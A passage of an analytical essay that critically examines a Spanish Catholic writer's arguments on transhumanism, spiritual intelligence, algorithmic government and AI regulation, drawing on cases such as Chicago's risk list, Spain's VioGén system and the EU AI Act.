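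Cortina's last question was whether the new stage of evolution would make people happier and give their lives more meaning. He had told Constenla that happiness would come from following the law of love, not from applying technology to human beings. Diéguez is also unsure that several more decades of life would make people happier, because much depends on how they use them, but he still thinks the extra years are desirable. A technology can be worth having even if, like painkillers, it does not bring happiness.

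The article ends with what Cortina calls a synthetic formula for progress:

P = (DSI + DHI + DTR) × DTE

P is progress, DSI is inclusive sustainable development, DHI is integral human development (the development of the whole person), and DTR is responsible technoscientific development. DTE is the transcendent and spiritual dimension, which he says shapes the human person and multiplies the rest. He gave no units and probably did not mean anyone to calculate with the formula, but invented scores can show what follows from where he chose to add and where to multiply. Here the three kinds of development are scored from 0 to 10 and DTE from 0 to 1.

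| Imaginary society | DSI | DHI | DTR | DTE | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate in everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Clean and humane, with irresponsible technology | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Badly developed but deeply spiritual | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Excellent development, no spiritual dimension | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last society has ended poverty, protected nature and made its technology safe, yet it scores zero for progress. Few secular readers would accept that. Cortina could reply that no human society can score zero, because every person has a spiritual dimension. But if everyone has that dimension equally, it doesn't affect how societies compare. If it varies, as his call to increase spiritual intelligence implies, someone has to judge how spiritual a society is, and a defender of freedom should be reluctant to let a government do that.

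Because Cortina adds the three kinds of development, the clean and humane society can make up for irresponsible technology with good results on the environment. This fits badly with his demand for firm limits, since good results elsewhere do not excuse breaking a limit. The UN Development Programme had a similar problem with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Until 2010 the index was a simple average, so a high income could compensate for poor schooling. The programme now multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which makes compensation harder. If Cortina had multiplied all four of his terms, the society with irresponsible technology would also have scored zero.

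Cortina could also have avoided the trouble with secular readers by offering the three kinds of development to everyone and the spiritual dimension to those who believe in it. In the same article he divides Pope Francis's *Laudato si'* in this way, into an appeal to the whole human family for an ecological conversion and a second part, on integral ecology and Christian spirituality, that the Pope addresses to Catholics. He had already used the idea of conversion in the title of his 2017 essay for the Catalan theological review Temes d'Avui, "Ecological conversion in the face of the ideology of transhumanism".

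### What has to stay the same

The Frontiere article of 2020 is gloomier. Cortina wrote that transhumanists' "globalist agenda" was advancing unstoppably, but he offered little evidence beyond a list of technologies. "Globalist" is an odd criticism from someone who wanted a global ethics and had presented a UN agenda as the alternative ten months earlier. He still hoped that advanced humanism would lead the digital and biological revolution. The article closes with ten questions, including how to build such a humanism, a question his 2017 book was supposed to answer.

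He also repeated a 2013 passage that makes natural law the foundation of legislation and universal ethics. Natural law is the theory that reason can discover moral rules in human nature. Non-believers can in principle use it too, but it requires something in human nature that lasts. Cortina told Constenla that the human species was open and evolving, and had changed biologically and neurologically over the past ten thousand years. He told Hogar de la Madre that advanced humanism defends the human essence. These statements are consistent if the essence is the soul, which stays the same while the body and brain change, but a reader who does not believe in a soul needs another account of what lasts.

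Diéguez denies that there is a fixed essence that technology must never alter. He told Catalán that society should agree on clear criteria for enhancement but remain free to revise them, since nobody can know the moral ideals of future generations. He wants neither a free market in enhancements nor a total ban. He does not mention Cortina in the interview and is not known to be answering him.

Cortina can accept much of this, because he too permits enhancement within limits and says that the species evolves. He and Diéguez disagree about whether every limit is open to revision. The 2020 article reprints Serra's point about the ban on heritable genetic changes. Under Diéguez's approach, a later generation could lift the ban if the technique became safe, whereas Cortina wants some limits to be "uncrossable". Cortina could argue that people who have altered their own minds are poor judges of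 whether the alteration was wise. But Diéguez also expects citizens to guard their individual rights, so he does not leave everything to current preferences. The 1948 declaration protects such rights without a theory of human essence, and Cortina would need to show that this protection is not enough.

Jurado's challenge comes from inside Catholic thought. He teaches at Comillas, a Jesuit university in Madrid, and published his article in its journal, Razón y Fe. He submitted it in February 2024, although the issue is dated 2023. He criticises humanists who defend human uniqueness with weak arguments, such as the claim that only people teach. Experienced ants also lead novices to food and adjust their pace to them. Jurado argues that humanists who rely on such claims have to retreat with each new discovery about animals or machines. Out of courtesy he does not name his targets, and he does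 not cite Cortina, so it is not known whether he had Cortina in mind.

The criticism still applies to spiritual intelligence. Jurado González accepts the phrase only as a figure of speech, and notes that the theory of multiple intelligences has been severely criticized for lack of evidence. Howard Gardner, the psychologist who proposed the theory, argued in 2000 against adding a spiritual intelligence to his list. Cortina needs spiritual intelligence to be a real capacity, because he expects it to grow and to keep human intelligence ahead of AI.

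His texts contain a reply. In 2018 he said that strong AI was far off, which is more cautious than the "never" that Jurado attacks. He also refused to treat the brain as supreme, and told Constenla that what really matters is making other people happy. Jurado reaches a similar position, placing human dignity in the capacity for relationships between people who share the same weakness and suffering. He doubts that an AI could win our affection if we knew what it was, but that doubt looks weaker now that many people have become attached to chatbots they know are machines. These attachments do not threaten Cortina's belief in the soul, which does not depend on whose company people prefer, but he gives non-believers no reason to share it.

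## Technology and political power: his lectures and interviews from 2021

Cortina's criticism of transhumanism became more political in November 2021. He told Ciudad Nueva, the Spanish magazine of the Catholic Focolare movement, that transhumanism was being put forward as the ideology of a post-pandemic "New World Order", and he warned of a worldwide scientific and technological totalitarianism. The interview, Gómez's *¿A dónde lleva el Transhumanismo?* (2021), gives his answers directly.

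### A techno-religion and a world order

Cortina called transhumanism a "techno-religion" because it promises salvation from death and puts a superintelligence in God's place. He said he first noticed this when he studied certain Oxford philosophers and Silicon Valley gurus. The comparison suits transhumanists who expect to live forever, but it describes their hopes rather than how much power they have. The philosopher Valentina Gaudiano, whom the magazine interviewed for the same feature, also feared a new religion. Unlike Cortina, she listed things worth learning from the movement, including its wish to relieve suffering and the value it places on the body.

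His main evidence for the political claim was TransVision, the fifteenth world summit of transhumanists, which he said had met at the Madrid medical association in early October 2021 to discuss prolonging life indefinitely. He did not object to serious research on ageing, but he did object to the movement prophesying immortality while asking for money and for links with global political and health institutions. These requests show that transhumanists were organised and wanted influence. They also suggest that transhumanists did not yet have much, since supporters of a world order's ideology would hardly need to ask for recognition.

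He added that people at "globalist" forums were calling the pandemic a great opportunity to speed up an existing plan. He named no forum, but he probably meant the World Economic Forum, which holds the Davos meetings. In June 2020 it launched the Great Reset initiative with the then Prince Charles. Cortina was right about the talk of opportunity, since the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, called the pandemic a narrow window of opportunity to rebuild economies to be greener and fairer. Schwab published a book on the subject with Thierry Malleret that July.

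Other people have attached much larger claims to the name, such as that an elite planned the pandemic, or that the Forum intends to abolish private property and set up a world government. There is no evidence for either claim, and the Forum cannot make laws. The slogan about owning nothing and being happy comes from a 2016 Forum video of predictions, which drew on a Danish politician's imaginary account of city life in 2030. Cortina did not tell Gómez that anyone had planned the pandemic, but his phrase about an existing plan could be read that way.

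World government was already one of his themes before the pandemic. In *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge* (Cortina, 2025), first published in November 2019, he repeated a story from the Mexican writer Alberto Villasana. Albert Pike, an American Freemason, supposedly wrote to the Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini in 1871 with a plan for three world wars that would produce a New World Order. The letter, said to be in the British Museum's library, is almost certainly a fabrication. Even William Guy Carr, who popularised the story in the 1950s, admitted that the museum had no record of it, and the plan refers to political Zionism almost twenty years before anyone coined the word "Zionism". Cortina expressed no doubt about the letter, and the article was republished unchanged on this point in September 2025.

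In the same article, Cortina expressed the more serious fear that people might hand all power to a superintelligence with unlimited knowledge and no empathy, which could lead to a "cybernetic dictatorship". He then asked whether the Antichrist would use it to dominate humanity. The fear of such a dictatorship does not depend on the prophecy or on Pike's letter, because any person or machine able to outplan every opponent would be hard to remove from power.

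By June 2024 he had also turned against the UN's 2030 Agenda, which he had favoured in 2019. In *Technocratic Paradigm vs. Comprehensive Human Development* (Cortina, 2024), he linked transhumanism to a "globalitarianism" that draws on the 2030 Agenda and on proposals for a "multipolar New World Order". But a multipolar world, in which several powers compete, is nearly the opposite of world government, and none of the agenda's 17 goals concerns human enhancement. He now proposed a "2033 agenda" for the two-thousandth anniversary of the Redemption and based advanced humanism on Christian anthropology, Catholic social doctrine and Catholic teaching about the end of time.

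He had somewhat better evidence in October 2025, when he reissued another article from 2019 as *Immortality* (Cortina, 2025). He was responding to a recorded conversation in which Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussed organ transplants as a way to prolong life. These men do hold power, and a ruler who did not age would remove one of the few reliable limits on dictatorship, but the recording shows only that they are interested in living longer.

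### The lecture to the bishops

Cortina set out his political argument most fully at a meeting of bishops and theologians that the Spanish Episcopal Conference held on 4 and 5 June 2024. By then he was teaching at the Universitat Internacional de Catalunya (UIC) in Barcelona. The record is a summary by staff at the Catholic news site Exaudi, *A look at Transhumanism from Theology* (2024), so the wording may not be his. He set a text for discussion under each of his six headings, including texts by Max More, a leading transhumanist thinker, and José María Lassalle, a philosopher of law who has written on the collapse of liberal democracy in the digital revolution.

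| Heading | Cortina's claim | Text for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Change of era | Digital and biological revolutions are leading to the singularity | More, on going beyond human limits |
| Institutions | Global governance allows elites to form that aspire to be posthuman | The Transhumanist Declaration |
| Sovereignty | Rule by algorithm threatens democracy and freedom | Lassalle, on algorithmic government of the world |
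| Society | Technology could create technological and genetic castes | Nick Bostrom, on benefits for all humanity |
| Policy | A new capitalism could acquire totalitarian power over life | The Biopolitics Observatory of a Spanish association, on genetic data |
| Economy | Automation and deregulated platforms can threaten the welfare state | Pope Francis, on the common good in the digital age |

Three of the six texts were by transhumanists, so the bishops could read the movement's arguments firsthand. Bostrom's text does not entirely fit Cortina's account of the movement, because in it Bostrom calls for the safe and widely shared benefits that Cortina accuses transhumanists of neglecting.

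Under the first heading, Cortina placed the singularity "in the coming years". This is compatible with his 2018 remark that strong AI was "far" off, because his test for strong AI was consciousness. A month after the lecture, he examined consciousness in an Exaudi article on "cyberimmortality". He distinguished consciousness in the scientific sense, a state of knowing oneself and one's surroundings with its material base in the brain, from conscience, the inner place where a person listens to truth, goodness and God. The Spanish word *conciencia* covers both, which may help explain why he so often moves from whether a machine is aware to whether it can make moral decisions.

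His claim about institutions is partly right about the elites but weak on the cause. Elon Musk co-founded a company that makes brain implants, and Sam Altman of OpenAI put $180 million into one that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. But both companies rely on private wealth and investors, and neither needed a new system of global governance. If anything, the lack of international rules gives such companies more freedom.

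Under "policy" Cortina used the term biopower, which the French philosopher Michel Foucault popularized for power over the bodies, health and reproduction of a population. The text he set warned that the genetic data of millions of people could become a source of enormous political power. Events in Xinjiang support the warning, although a national government collected the data there, not a global elite. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities were collecting DNA samples from residents aged 12 to 65.

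Under the last heading, Cortina returned to the worry about public finances that had led him to favour a robot tax in 2017, and added the platform economy, in which apps assign work to drivers and couriers. He blamed deregulation, but Spain had by then tightened its rules. A 2021 law presumes that delivery riders are employees and requires companies to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms affect working conditions. A 2024 EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to dismiss a platform worker.

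### Algocracy and the Chicago police

Algocracy is government in which algorithms make the decisions, either without human intervention, as when a speed camera issues a fine, or through an official who signs but in practice follows the computer. According to Exaudi, Cortina told the bishops that algocracy could concentrate power as never before, displace traditional forms of government and lead to a "techno-totalitarian" global power. Lassalle gave a similar warning, and the image of a "cyber leviathan" comes from the title of his 2019 book.

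The AI researcher Schorlemmer writes in his 2019 article for Quadern de les Idees that police in Chicago used algorithms to draw "heat maps" for finding people likely to be involved in a shooting, and that a later study found no fall in crime but more arrests in certain groups. The study he links to, a 2016 evaluation by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, concerns a list of people, not a map. The police had ranked 426 residents as at the highest risk of gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list as a source of suspects.

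The case supports part of Cortina's warning. A score meant to prevent violence seems to have made the people it identified easier to arrest, and they had no say in it. However, officers still decided whom to arrest, and Chicago dropped the programme in 2019. A public authority misused a poor tool and was able to give it up, so the case does not show algorithms displacing government.

Spain offers a closer example of an algorithm that determines decisions. Its police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officers may change the score, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept it in 95% of cases. If the formula underestimates the danger, a woman may get too little protection, even though an officer formally made the decision.

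Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also generally doesn't cover predictions about places, so a true heat map would probably be legal. For high-risk systems, including many in policing, the Act requires oversight by people who can override the result and who know the danger of trusting it too readily. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for policing.

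In *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Cortina, 2026), an article of 25 May 2026, Cortina compares four models for a biotechnological society. The first three, which he takes from Lassalle, are a "silicon Calvinism" in California, which looks for salvation in efficiency, a "nihilistic Confucianism" in Shenzhen, and technical regulation in Brussels. The fourth is the social doctrine of the Church. He complains that Brussels regulates the risks of AI without defining the purposes it should serve. But a state with citizens of many beliefs has good reason to forbid particular harms and let people choose their own purposes. The EU's AI Act also contains more moral judgement than he acknowledges, since it bans social scoring and harmful manipulation. Cortina writes approvingly of the Vatican City decree on AI that took effect in January 2025, although it also uses a list of prohibitions and, as he notes,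 was inspired by the EU law.

### Vital intelligence

At UIC, Cortina proposed that "vital intelligence" should lead the development of AI. The undated announcement of the talk, UIC Barcelona's *Advanced humanism in the ethical development of artificial intelligence*, does not define the term. The term is also the title of a 2016 book by the Catalan philosopher Jordi Pigem, who sees intelligence as a property of life as a whole, not only of brains or computers. Cortina was to present vital intelligence as the way to an integral ecology, alongside a deeper democracy that could resist "biopolitical totalitarianisms". His idea of full personal development included some "integration" with the new technologies.

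The proposal would change what a developer measures. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for lonely people. It would usually measure how many people use the chatbot and how long they talk. A company that put living beings first would also check whether users sleep better and see more of their friends after six months, and would change the product if they did not. It would also measure the electricity and water the system uses. A regulator could require the company to publish these results and let outside researchers check them.

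Cortina's phrase does not help with the harder cases. Some users may feel happier with the chatbot while seeing fewer people, and two developers who both believe in vital intelligence could disagree about whether to withdraw it. A regulator would need to set a threshold, such as a certain fall in human contact, and defend it with evidence. The closest legal rule to his principle is the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, but VioGén shows that oversight may achieve little if the person in charge nearly always accepts the system's output.

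### Is the talk of superintelligence a distraction?

Schorlemmer used the Chicago case to argue more broadly that asking whether machines could surpass human intelligence distracts researchers from how information technology should serve the common good now. Large companies already collect people's data to predict their behaviour, and can earn more if they also learn to change it. He expected the first effects of AI to come from specialised programs in everyday devices, and feared that these would strengthen those who already hold power. He also criticised researchers who try to align AI with human values, because he thought they did not question this economic model.

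Schorlemmer wrote about transhumanists and his own profession, and does not name Cortina. But a critic who warns of posthuman elites also keeps attention on the future that transhumanists advertise. In the 2021 interview, Cortina spent far longer on immortality and a new species than on any system then in use.

He told Gómez that transhumanism had not yet reached the general public under its own name but was arriving through robots, AI and devices that people already used. His 2024 lecture covered data capture and platform work. But he rarely gives a case with a victim, a responsible body and a remedy, which readers need to judge whether a warning is true.

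The objection has also lost some force since 2019, because AI systems are now general enough that questions about machines more capable than people have become practical. The two concerns also overlap, because rules that let outsiders inspect a police algorithm or a chatbot give a society practice in controlling stronger systems.

### The articles of 2026

Cortina's most recent statements are his article of 25 May 2026 and its sequel of 1 June, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Cortina, 2026). Both mostly summarize and quote other texts. The first covers texts including the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican document on transhumanism and posthumanism. The second is about Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI.

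Cortina mostly relays Pope Leo's message for the 2026 World Communications Day when he discusses generative AI. Leo warned of systems that imitate faces and voices, of people who treat a chatbot as an all-knowing friend, and of programs that present statistical probability as knowledge. Cortina adds that new technologies are "a good servant but a very bad master". He still warns that an algocracy could replace democracy, though he now calls this a possibility and attributes the warning to the Church.

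The encyclical is more definite about who holds power and what to do than Cortina's earlier work. According to Cortina, Leo says that private transnational companies now command more resources than many governments. The Pope asks for legal frameworks, independent oversight and public control over the use of data. He also sets one clear limit by forbidding anyone to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to an artificial system. Cortina had been asking for limits since 2013 but had not named one this exact.

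The Pope's diagnosis of world politics differs from Cortina's. Leo regrets the crisis of the multilateral system, in which states settle problems together, and calls for more diplomacy and cooperation between nations. Cortina summarises these passages with evident approval, but does not mention that two years earlier he had told the bishops that global governance was allowing posthuman elites to form.
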